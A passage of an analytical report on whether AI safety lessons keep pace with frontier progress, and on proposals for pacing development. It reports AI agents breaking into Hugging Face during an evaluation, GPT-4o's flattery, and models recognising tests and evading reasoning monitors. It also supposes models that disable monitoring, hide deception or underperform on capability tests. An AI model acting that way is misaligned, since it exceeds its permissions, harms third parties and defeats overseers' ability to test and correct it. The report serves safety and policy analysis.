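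The division doesn't account for overlap between cycles. A law that passed last year can take effect within the eight months, though one proposed today probably can't. If the period is short, most of the new laws that will matter have already been proposed.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, compare the same two speeds as an inequality:

τ<sub>capability</sub> < τ<sub>response</sub>

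The left side of the inequality is the usual interval between important changes to deployed systems, and the right side is the time people need to assess a change and put an adequate response in place. When the inequality holds, AI changes again before people have finished responding to the last change.

They add that safeguards may still work despite this mismatch, because existing restrictions may already cover the change or a developer may postpone deployment until the response is ready. For example, a bank that requires a person to approve every payment an AI suggests may not need a new rule for each new model. The mismatch becomes worrying when developers repeatedly deploy important changes before anyone can assess or contain the effects.

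### How fast developers learn

OpenAI released nine numbered successors to GPT-5 between August 2025 and November 2026, about one every seven weeks. Anthropic released eight top-tier models after Claude Opus 4 between May 2025 and November 2026, about one every ten weeks. Larger steps come less often, but the gap between them has shortened. GPT-5 came 29 months after GPT-4, and GPT-6 came 13 months after GPT-5.

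A learning cycle is often longer than the interval between releases, because a lesson from one model can come too late for the next. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 on May 28, 2026, and Claude Fable 5 12 days later, so it can't have trained Fable 5 on what customers discovered about Opus 4.8. Developers can correct some faults quickly by changing a filter or adding a little training. Correcting a fault that comes from the main training run may have to wait months for the next run. If a lesson takes effect only in the release after next, the cycle is about four months long, and eight months allow two cycles instead of four.

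Some corrections are much faster than that. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. It admitted afterwards that its standard tests had missed the problem and their results had looked good, that some expert testers had felt something was slightly off, and that it had no specific test for flattery before release. It promised to add one.

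The episode also shows that the length of a cycle depends on the harm. Millions of users can notice flattery in a weekend, but it takes longer to notice that people have grown attached to a model. When OpenAI later removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT altogether, users who were attached to it protested. A company that releases a model every seven weeks will release the next one long before it can observe an effect that takes a year to develop.

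OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal use of a long-running model after failures that its tests had missed, and later resumed use with stronger safeguards.

### How fast governments learn

Laws take longer, and how long they take to go into effect after passage varies widely. The New York and California dates come partly from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), and the new European dates from The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

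| Law | Final approval | Duties apply | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 3 months |
| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | January 2027 | 12 months |
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | May 2024 | December 2027 and August 2028 | 42 and 50 months |

The two state laws require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The European duties cover AI in sensitive uses such as hiring and medical devices, which involve far more companies and need detailed technical standards, and that explains part of the difference. The EU had planned to apply these duties from August 2026 and August 2027, but an amendment in July 2026 postponed them by 16 and 12 months respectively.

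These waits don't include the time it took to write and pass the laws. California's legislature took up an earlier safety bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, and the governor vetoed it that September. Counting from that bill, California needed almost two years to get a frontier safety law into force, even though SB 53 took effect only three months after the governor signed it. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than six and a half years before the first high-risk duties will apply. The two-year cycle in the example is therefore close to the time California took and optimistic for Europe.

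Governments can act much faster when they already have the power they need. Italy's data protection authority used an existing privacy law to ban ChatGPT in late March 2023, four months after its launch. It lifted the ban in April after OpenAI made changes that included a tool for checking users' ages. In June 2026, three days after Claude Fable 5 was released, the US government barred all non-US nationals from using it. Anthropic withdrew the model from everyone, and the government lifted the restriction on June 30.

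The Italian case is closer to a full learning cycle because the authority named specific problems and the company corrected some of them. The American order shows only that a government can stop a release within days. That gives people time to learn, but they still have to find out what is wrong with the model and how to fix it.

OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) argues that conventional policy should work if AI spreads like earlier technologies. If superintelligence instead arrives at a speed people have never experienced, it argues, people should not expect typical regulation to do much, and developers would probably have to work closely with the executive branches of several governments. This view fits the record above, since the fastest public responses came from agencies. It also suits a company that would rather avoid detailed laws, although OpenAI has since asked for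 some. Writing for OpenAI in September, Lehane (2026) said in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that policymakers have a "closing window" to establish lasting safeguards, and called on Congress to pass mandatory national safety requirements.

Faster AI progress could also make governments' responses worse. Chan and colleagues point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that it already takes years to understand a new technology's effects and develop a suitable response, and that this work may not speed up when AI research does. Hurried decision-makers might pass restrictions that are too broad or unenforceable. But rapid progress could also draw their attention to the problem, and better AI forecasting could help them prepare. Neither would do much to shorten consultation periods, court cases or the training of inspectors.

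### The Hugging Face break-in

A recent incident illustrates these speeds. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR published the results of an independent inquiry in August. AI companies signed voluntary commitments with the White House on September 29. The first deadline under them is December 31, according to Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). California sued OpenAI on November 16, according to the Los Angeles Times's *California sues OpenAI* (November 2026).

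OpenAI released GPT-6 and GPT-6.1 in September and GPT-6.2 in November. The inquiry came out before GPT-6, early enough to affect how OpenAI monitored and released it but probably too late to affect its main training. The first deadline for the voluntary commitments falls after all three releases. A court may take years to decide the lawsuit, and by then the models involved will be obsolete.

The commitments also cover much more than this incident, so they were not purely a response to it. Even if the break-in did cause them, more than five months passed between the harm and the first deadline of a *voluntary* rule, so an eight-month period has room for one such cycle.

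From January, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Legislators wrote that rule before the break-in. A standing duty to report like this one removes some of the delay before anyone outside the company starts to investigate an incident, but it doesn't speed up the changes that follow.

### How long before everyone has it

For misuse, it also matters how much time passes between the leading companies' models gaining a dangerous ability and almost anyone being able to get it cheaply. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls this period an adaptation buffer, because defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and have some time to prepare.

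The buffer is temporary because the cost of matching any given level of ability falls steeply once somebody has reached it, even though the best model in the world costs more to build each year. Toner writes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. A government can fairly easily keep track of the few companies that build the largest models, but to keep a given ability away from terrorists forever, it would eventually have to watch everyone with a good computer.

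Toner therefore wants governments to use the buffer to strengthen society's defences. Examples include helping power grid operators improve their security, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpiling protective equipment. Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying the open release of dangerous abilities, and researchers can start it sooner by forecasting those abilities earlier.

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, give a rough idea of how long the buffer lasts. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the latest estimate, comparing models on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The best open-weight model on December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched the score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier.

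That figure overstates the time defenders had. Kimi's weights became public on November 4, 64 days after Fable 5.1 came out, and the lag has grown by a day each day since. If the two models are equally dangerous, the buffer for Fable 5.1's abilities lasted 64 days. Raschka found lags of roughly two to six months at the release of several other open-weight models.

The lag in hacking ability seems to be longer. The UK government's AI Security Institute compared open and closed models on 70 short cybersecurity tasks and on simulated attacks against computer networks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the best open-weight model in July 2026, GLM-5.2, was four months behind on the short tasks and almost seven behind on the simulated attacks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects further estimates of the lag.

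| Estimate | Date | Ability | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in 2025 |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | 3 months, or 2 at release |

These estimates show no clear trend. AISI found that the gap in hacking was narrowing, but Epoch AI's later figure is near the top of AISI's range. The general lag has stayed between two and four months. AISI warns that its results do not predict how soon open models will match the large jumps in hacking ability that came with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

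Public benchmarks may make open models look closer to closed models than they are. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. If real-world attacks are more like the private tests, defenders have some extra time.

### What defenders do with half a year

Six months is long enough to find many flaws but may be too short to fix them. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected companies early access to Claude Mythos so that they could find weaknesses in important software before attackers did. The first 50 partners soon found more than 10,000 serious ones. But by September, according to the security researcher Patrick Garrity, fewer than 1% of the flaws discovered had been fixed, because people still do most of the checking and repair.

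A fix can even help attackers, because developers of open-source software often publish it before users receive the update that contains it. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each. For flaws like these, defenders have from when the fix is published until users install the update, which is far less than six months.

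Many organisations that need protection are slow to change. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week while a hospital can't. But the article also reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the July break-in, and that its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can help stop millions more. Open models help defenders, but a hospital benefits only once somebody has installed the software and can act on its warnings.

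Several buffers can also overlap. If a company releases a model every seven weeks and open models trail by six months, three or four generations of closed models have no open equivalent at any time. Not every release brings a new danger, but defenders may have to prepare for more than one threat at a time. Toner is pessimistic about a world in which several new kinds of misuse arrive within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval.

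Some buffers may already have ended. OpenAI had recently said that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats when Toner concluded in 2025 that the buffer for that ability had begun. If open models trail in biology by about as much as they do in general, that buffer has probably ended.

Even so, the case for using the buffer holds whether timelines are short or long. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to transform the economy slowly, yet they reach much the same conclusion as Toner. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they argue that policymakers who don't invest in resilience now may later have to take extraordinary measures that are more burdensome and less effective.

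Toner limits the argument to misuse. People have long experience adapting to criminals' use of new tools, but none with machines more capable than themselves. The buffer also doesn't protect against an AI that escapes its developer's control, because that danger begins with the most advanced model, often before anyone outside the company can use it.

### What the public sees late

Companies use new models internally before they release them, so the public has less time to learn than the company does. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave access only to selected organisations. The public got a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, nine weeks later. Mythos Preview's existence had leaked in March, so Anthropic's staff had the model before the announcement.

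For the public, the available period is therefore shorter:

public's time to learn = available period − time the company uses a model before release

Suppose automated AI research is eight months away and a company uses each model for three months before releasing it. The last model the public sees before then is one the company already had by month five. Five months is enough time for two complete two-month cycles, while the company has time for four in the full eight months.

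Outside researchers whose safety work requires looking inside a model are further behind, because they can usually do this only with open-weight models. If those models trail the best released models by three to seven months, they trail the company's internal models by six to ten. When AI research is automated, these researchers will be studying systems about as capable as those the company had at the start of the eight months, or earlier.

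Internal use does have advantages, because it exposes fewer people to a faulty model and lets the company watch closely and stop quickly. Companies have also begun to treat it as a form of deployment that needs its own safeguards. Lehane writes that OpenAI introduced a compulsory alignment evaluation for GPT-6 Astra before allowing wider use inside the company, and is developing a framework for reporting serious misalignment incidents, including internal ones. Prompt reports of this kind would let outsiders learn from a model they can't use, but would not reveal the problems that customers are good at finding and nobody at the company thought to look for.

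### Whether lessons carry over to stronger systems

A completed cycle is of little use if its lesson no longer holds for the next model, and the longer the cycle takes, the more models change in the meantime. If the length of tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it grows about 1.5-fold during a two-month developer cycle and about a hundredfold during a two-year legislative cycle. A developer can therefore reasonably hope that a fix for one model will mostly work on a slightly better one, while a legislator has to write a rule for systems that hardly resemble the ones that prompted it.

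Some evidence suggests that lessons from limited use carry over to wider use. OpenAI found that when it improved its long-running model on tests built from real failures, the model also behaved more safely in actual use. The company takes this as support for iterative deployment. But OpenAI compared two versions of the same model, so the result is weaker evidence about a much more capable one.

Continuity between successive models is a more general reason for optimism. A model that deceives its developers skilfully will probably have predecessors that did so clumsily. Developers can catch the clumsy attempts, study their causes and test remedies while the stakes are low. This works best when ability grows gradually and developers look for the cause of a failure. If they only train the model until the visible signs disappear, they may produce one that hides the same behaviour better.

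The strongest objection is that some failures can appear only past the threshold. Suppose a model would disable its monitoring software if it could. A weak version never succeeds and perhaps never tries, so it builds up a long record of good behaviour, exactly as a model with no such tendency would. Sienicki and Sienicki cite earlier work that separates what a model is able to do from what it tends to do, and testing one reveals little about the other. The difference between the two models starts to matter when the first becomes strong enough to succeed, and by then a failure may be impossible to correct.

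The seriousness of this objection depends on whether dangerous tendencies usually show before models can act on them effectively. If they do, four more cycles could be very valuable. But a model that behaves well until it can get away with behaving badly could give false confidence even after sixty cycles. So far, deployed models have often misbehaved clumsily and in plain view, which supports the optimistic view. This record is less reassuring about future models, because it leaves out any misbehaviour that nobody noticed.

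Newer models are also getting better at recognising tests. In 2024 Claude 3 Opus attracted attention when it seemed to realise that somebody was testing it. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), reports more signs than before that the model knew it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

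An invented example shows how this can mislead a developer. One model misbehaves in 1% of real tasks but recognises half of all tests and behaves perfectly in those, so the developer measures a failure rate of 0.5%. The next model misbehaves in 1.5% of real tasks but recognises 80% of tests, so the measured rate falls to 0.3%. The developer concludes that the last cycle's fix worked, although the new model misbehaves more often in real tasks.

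Recognising a test doesn't always change a model's behaviour, and developers can partly correct for it by making tests more realistic. But it makes evidence from real use more valuable relative to evidence from tests. This is one of the best arguments for deploying models and watching them closely, and it means more is lost as the time for public use shrinks.

Lessons about people should last longer than lessons about models. Users will probably still enjoy flattery when the next model comes out, and hospitals will still take months to install updates. If a government spends the next eight months speeding up repairs to hospital software, that work will be useful no matter which model finds the flaws. But a company that improves its monitoring over the same period will have to test it again on every new model, and it can't be sure the results will hold for the first model that does AI research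 without people.

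## Whether the period can be lengthened

OpenAI wrote in its 2023 plan for AGI that many people at the company thought it would be safest to reach AGI soon and have a slow takeoff from there. On this view, moving quickly now gives developers more time later, when time is worth more. By the end of 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were proposing limits on how fast the most capable AI may advance.

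### The argument for starting early

A long timeline with an equally slow takeoff would be safer still, because it would add years of preparation. The argument therefore depends on two claims, that an early start makes a slow takeoff more likely and that the extra months during takeoff are worth the years lost before it.

One argument starts from the claim that people learn more in a month of takeoff than in a month before it. During takeoff, safety researchers can experiment on powerful systems instead of guessing what they will be like. Legislators tend to respond to harms they have seen, and people adapt to tools they use.

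The next premise concerns compute overhang, which is computing power that developers have not yet used to build the strongest AI it would allow. If developers stopped building stronger AI for two years while the supply of chips kept growing 3.3-fold a year, the first company to resume would have about 11 times as much compute as before the pause. Capability could then jump, whereas it rises in smaller steps if developers use new chips as they arrive.

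The last premise is that a few developers can agree to slow down more easily than many. In 2023 the leading companies were few, Western and mostly willing to talk about catastrophic risk. A later start might have involved more companies and countries, and less caution.

The main objection is that nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff. A company can decide when to train its next model, but how fast AI improves afterwards depends largely on how strongly AI speeds up AI research. If that effect is strong, starting early makes the same fast takeoff happen sooner and leaves less time to learn from deployed AI before it.

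The overhang premise is also weaker than it looks. Suppose compute and better algorithms each provide half of all progress, and developers pause for six months while chips accumulate. When they resume, they have six months of extra compute but no new algorithms, so they make about three months' worth of progress at once, and the pause still gains about three months. Moving quickly doesn't use up a fixed stock of chips either, because successful products attract the money to buy more. Companies that profit from moving quickly also have an incentive to believe it is safe.

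### The premises after 2026

The first premise has held up best. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, argues that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models were too weak to act coherently in the world or to deceive anyone much. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models, he writes, are an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong. If the valuable time for studying alignment has arrived, the first premise is now a reason to slow down.

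Nobody has tested the overhang premise, because no leading developer stopped for long. Companies bought and used chips as fast as they could. This may have prevented a sudden jump, but progress at Anthropic still sped up to about twice its old pace, by METR's estimate.

The evidence on coordination is mixed. There are still only a few leading developers, and their heads now say publicly that they might need to slow down. Altman and Pachocki wrote in June that the world should have an international organisation able to slow frontier development when necessary, but also that commercial and national competition is hard to escape. According to Amodei, leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so each has a lot to lose by waiting.

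According to the 2023 plan, developers would probably need to slow down together at critical moments. They would move quickly early on in exchange for slowing down later, so the plan succeeds only if they do slow down.

### What the companies have proposed

The first large public call for a way to lengthen the period came from employees of frontier AI companies. Their July open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by 1,386 of them, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories want the option to slow development but aren't asking anyone to slow down yet, and they say that the technical and governance tools for doing so don't exist. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026) that Amodei signed the letter and Anthropic endorsed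 it.

Two developments persuaded Amodei to go further in September. AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Amodei worried that a similar swarm could take over much of the internet within six to 12 months. He proposed that independent evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development, and that governments then seek agreements with authoritarian states. He argued that an extra year or two before AI reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment.

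Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, makes the speed limit more specific. It outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. The limit would be a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve the capabilities of future ones.

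Anthropic also took two steps by itself. It delayed pretraining the next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to a statement quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Anthropic wanted time to improve its alignment and the security of its weights. It also introduced an experimental 14-day version of the waiting period.

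As Amodei words it, the waiting period restricts only research on capabilities, so a company could release the new model to customers during it. That would suit iterative deployment, because with a prompt release and a 90-day wait, outsiders could find some of the model's faults before it helped to build its successor.

### How six weeks becomes three days

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Amodei calls such a delay "very substantial" in a race this close, which may be true for Anthropic's position in the market.

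The delay shrinks because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. Staff and AI agents keep looking for better algorithms, and the company keeps adding chips. When pretraining starts in January, it can use better methods and more compute than it could have in November, so the later model should also be stronger. Anthropic mainly loses six weeks of the new model's help with research. If that help would have made research 6% faster (an invented figure), going without it for 42 days would set research back by about two and a half days.

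A waiting period does more because it applies to every new model, so researchers must always work with a somewhat outdated one. As progress accelerates, a 60-day-old model falls further behind the newest. Lifland estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait starting in January 2027 would delay a Superhuman AI Researcher by about two months and TED-AI by three and a half to five. This makes the generous assumption that companies apply the wait to every small improvement. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, report that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37.

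Both estimates use the AI Futures Project's simulation, so neither is independent evidence for the other. That simulation had badly underestimated how much AI would speed up research by November. The number of days is less reliable than the reason the delays are short, which is that any company that continues its research will recover much of the lost time.

Olle Häggström compares the race to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he writes that Anthropic's offer amounts to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when the driver should stop. The estimates support his view that the offer is small, since even the 60-to-90-day wait is well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei had hoped for in September.

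### Limits on compute and capability

Restricting the research itself would gain more time. In August, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, listed four options for the US government:

- a temporary pause on improving the most capable models
- minimum shares of compute for serving customers and for published safety research, such as 70% and 25%
- a rule that companies may use only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier for AI research
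- a limit on the risk each company may create, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, with independent assessors judging it

Larsen and Dean, two of the group's members, later turned the second option into a more detailed plan in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026). They estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of a company's compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. In an example with a slightly looser limit, capabilities research falls from 64% of compute to 19%, and the share for customers rises from 19% to 51%.

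In the full version of the plan, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log every computing job, sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would verify them. Because capabilities and safety research are hard to separate, they count anything that helps with both as capabilities work. They think a company determined to cheat could defeat their basic auditing method, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%.

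*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) rates caps on research compute as equal to or slightly better than waiting periods, and a combination of the two as best. A cap slows research immediately, while a waiting period has more effect later. A cap also creates its own overhang, because a company could move compute from serving customers back to research the day the cap ended. Governments would therefore need to lift the cap gradually.

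The table gives the estimated delays. The last column counts complete extra two-month developer cycles.

| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay | Extra developer cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | 0 |
| 14-day wait throughout takeoff | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2 weeks | 0 |
| 14-day wait throughout takeoff | TED-AI | 4 weeks | 0 |
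| 60-to-90-day wait | Superhuman AI Researcher | About 2 months | 1 |
| 60-to-90-day wait | TED-AI | 3.5–5 months | 1–2 |
| 15% cap on capabilities compute | Intelligence explosion | About a year | 6 |

None of these measures gains enough time for a two-year legislative cycle. Larsen and Dean therefore want governments to use the year to adopt a more lasting policy. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), their group prefers Plan A, which would delay superintelligence to 2040 by slowing research, making companies more open and spreading power across more companies and countries.

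How much time OpenAI's proposal would add depends on how long safeguards take. Under the limits that Altman and Brockman suggested in November, each increase in capability has to wait for adequate safeguards. This could add years if the safeguards are late, but it adds no time if they are ready when needed.

Such a limit needs a measure of ability, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text:

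perplexity = e<sup>−(average of ln *p*)</sup>

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to each word, or piece of a word, that actually came next. A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of ten, and a better model has a lower perplexity.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in the company's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expects a limit on perplexity to push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at its work without improving its text prediction.

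Kaplan's objection is strong. Text prediction is a useful target for researchers, who want a good score, but a company close to a legal limit would want a bad one and could easily make its model predict text worse. A limit based on several private tests would be harder to evade, although a model might recognise a test and do badly on purpose.

### Models of a slower takeoff

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, wrote a group of papers in autumn 2026 that quantify the tradeoff between speed and safety. All of them use the same model of the takeoff from an Automated Coder to TED-AI. At full speed, the takeoff lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of catastrophe. Both figures come from an example by the AI Futures Project.

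In the model, a company puts half of its compute into capabilities research and 5% into safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers. Total compute doubles every six months. Better AI also speeds up research, so the second half of the gain in capability takes only about three of the 18 months. The danger in any month is

danger = (*h* + *k* × *v*) × e<sup>−*S*</sup>

- *h* is the danger of having a model of the present capability in use.
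- *v* is how fast capability is rising, and *k* is the danger that comes with each unit of increase.
- *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. With 5% of compute going to safety research, it grows fast enough to halve the danger about every eight months.

Slowing down gives people time to learn more about safety before each new model arrives, but it also exposes the world to each model for more months. If safety research achieved nothing, a slower takeoff would only lengthen the exposure.

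*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares three companies racing each other with the same companies following a common rule that serves their joint interest. When they race, each company gets the full benefit of arriving earlier but bears only part of the danger its speed creates, so all three go faster than they would if they chose their speed together.

| Policy in the model | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
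|---|---|---|
| Companies race | 18 months | 75% |
| Move compute from customers to safety research, most of it early | 18 months | 51% |
| Do safety research first, then develop at the old speed | Up to 30 months | 8% |
| One limit on capabilities research for all companies | 69 months | 4.1% |

The second row comes from Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). It shows that a company could reduce the danger without lengthening the period, but that doing so would leave its customers worse off.

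The third row comes from Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), and it uses the overhang for safety research. A company first puts all its compute into safety research while its stock of chips keeps growing. After a year it has four times as many chips, so it can follow the original path of development with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and use much of the rest for safety. An overhang produces a jump only if companies may spend all of it on capabilities. Customers would lose everything they would have received in the first two years, which is 13% of the value over five years. With seven and a half months of preparation instead, they would lose 4.1%, if safety research is as productive as Gan's main estimate assumes.

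These percentages depend on assumed inputs, so they are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% are the AI Futures Project's judgements, and Gan chose the strength of the race so that companies would put half their compute into capabilities research. The low figures also depend on how much danger a month of safety research removes, which nobody has measured. To get from 75% to 4.1%, safety research has to keep halving the danger every eight months for almost six years.

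Because compute keeps growing, halving the share of it used for capabilities research lengthens takeoff only from 18 months to 22. By the same formula, lengthening takeoff to the 69 months requires cutting that share from 50% to about 0.06%, while total compute grows almost 3,000-fold. No company has offered a cut close to that size. Cutting the share to 15% gives about 25 months, seven more than at full speed, which is roughly consistent with Larsen and Dean's estimate of a year.

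The comparison between one company adopting the common limit and all of them adopting it depends less on the exact numbers. When a single company in the model adopts the limit, its rivals slow down only part of the way, so most of the benefit disappears. Gan also points out that the White House Accord of September 2026 provides for audits but doesn't limit speed. In the model, the accord doesn't slow the race at all, because each company still gains as much by going faster.

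### Bostrom on when to pause

The philosopher Nick Bostrom reaches a conclusion similar to OpenAI's 2023 position with a different argument. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he considers only the interests of people alive today and compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day. If superintelligence could cure ageing, some people who died during a delay could have been saved.

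His simplest calculation supposes that people have 40 more years to live on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. If building it carries a chance *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

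Bostrom argues that delaying launch can be worth it even when the risk is below the threshold, because safety research may soon make the risk much smaller. In his models, the best delay is usually short or a single-digit number of years. It is longest when safety research progresses fairly slowly. If progress is fast, a short wait is enough, and if there is almost none, waiting achieves little. For many settings, he recommends moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

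By a rough calculation, a pause can save lives on balance even if only living people count. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 0.75% of the world's population dies each year. If the risk of catastrophe is 20%, those people lose an 80% chance of being saved by AI, equivalent to losing 0.6% of everyone alive. Waiting a year is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than 0.6 percentage points. If the risk halved every year, waiting would be worthwhile for about four years.

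Counting future generations would justify a longer wait, because they would lose everything to extinction but little to a delay. Bostrom leaves that view aside in this paper, though in earlier work he found that it could justify very long delays.

The advice to go quickly and then pause is also harder to follow when AI does AI research. A company that has reached "harbour" has a system that could build its successor within months. Using that system internally may already be dangerous, so the pause would have to cover internal use as well as public release. It would also come when competition is fiercest, and Bostrom warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

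### Benefits forgone and regulatory capture

Amodei shares some of Bostrom's impatience. He believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Anyone who proposes a long delay should take into account the deaths that earlier cures would prevent.

People could still use existing AI if frontier development slowed. Under a compute cap, customers would get more computing power, and doctors and scientists could do more with the models they already have. Benefits that depend on much stronger AI would arrive later. In medicine, that delay might partly overlap with trials and approvals that take years anyway.

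Another objection is that the leading companies want rules that protect their own position. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term usually means that an industry controls the rules meant to restrain it. Karpf (2026) raises a related concern in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* He notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all.

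Sacks and Karpf share this suspicion but favor opposite policies. Sacks rejects the plan because of it, while Karpf thinks an unregulated race is likely to produce the worst outcomes and wants somebody other than Amodei to set the pace. The risk of regulatory capture also depends on the rule. Expensive mandatory tests could keep out small competitors if they applied to every company. A required wait before using a much stronger model for research would mainly restrict the companies with the strongest models, which currently include Anthropic. Governments could reduce the risk further by choosing the auditors themselves and exempting companies far behind the frontier.

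### China and the limits of an agreement

Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, mainly because an authoritarian state might build powerful AI first. He estimates that American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A US slowdown of several years would last far longer than that lead.

If the United States slowed down, China would also slow to some extent. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues point out that Chinese companies learn from the outputs of American models and could steal American algorithms, so they would have less to copy. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a country that is six months behind the leader and initially gets about 81% of its progress from the leader's discoveries. If the leader stops, the follower has fewer discoveries left to learn from as the gap closes, and it takes 12 months to catch up.

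Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that having about nine times as much AI compute as China gives the US a bigger advantage than a few months' lead in research. As AI takes over more of the work, compute increasingly determines how much research a country can do, so the US could slow down and still recover quickly. This depends on export controls that keep advanced chips from China, and Parrack discusses what would happen if they failed. In Gan's model, a follower with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12.

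Compute doesn't make every form of slowdown safe. In Gan's model, a rule that makes American companies use older models for research lowers the danger from those companies but raises the danger for the world if China keeps racing. The rule slows the leader most near the end of takeoff, when AI is very capable and the follower can catch up. Requiring minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research spreads the delay more evenly. The risk of the follower catching up is a serious problem for Amodei's waiting period if it grows long, but probably a small one at 60 days.

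Lifland concludes that a slowdown long enough to make the risk very small requires an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to buy time for negotiations. He would resume it only if negotiations failed, and then as slowly as the US could without losing. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI propose a coalition led by the US and China that would restrict large training runs and dangerous research while keeping today's safe uses of AI. Much of the proposal concerns verification, because the two countries don't trust each other.

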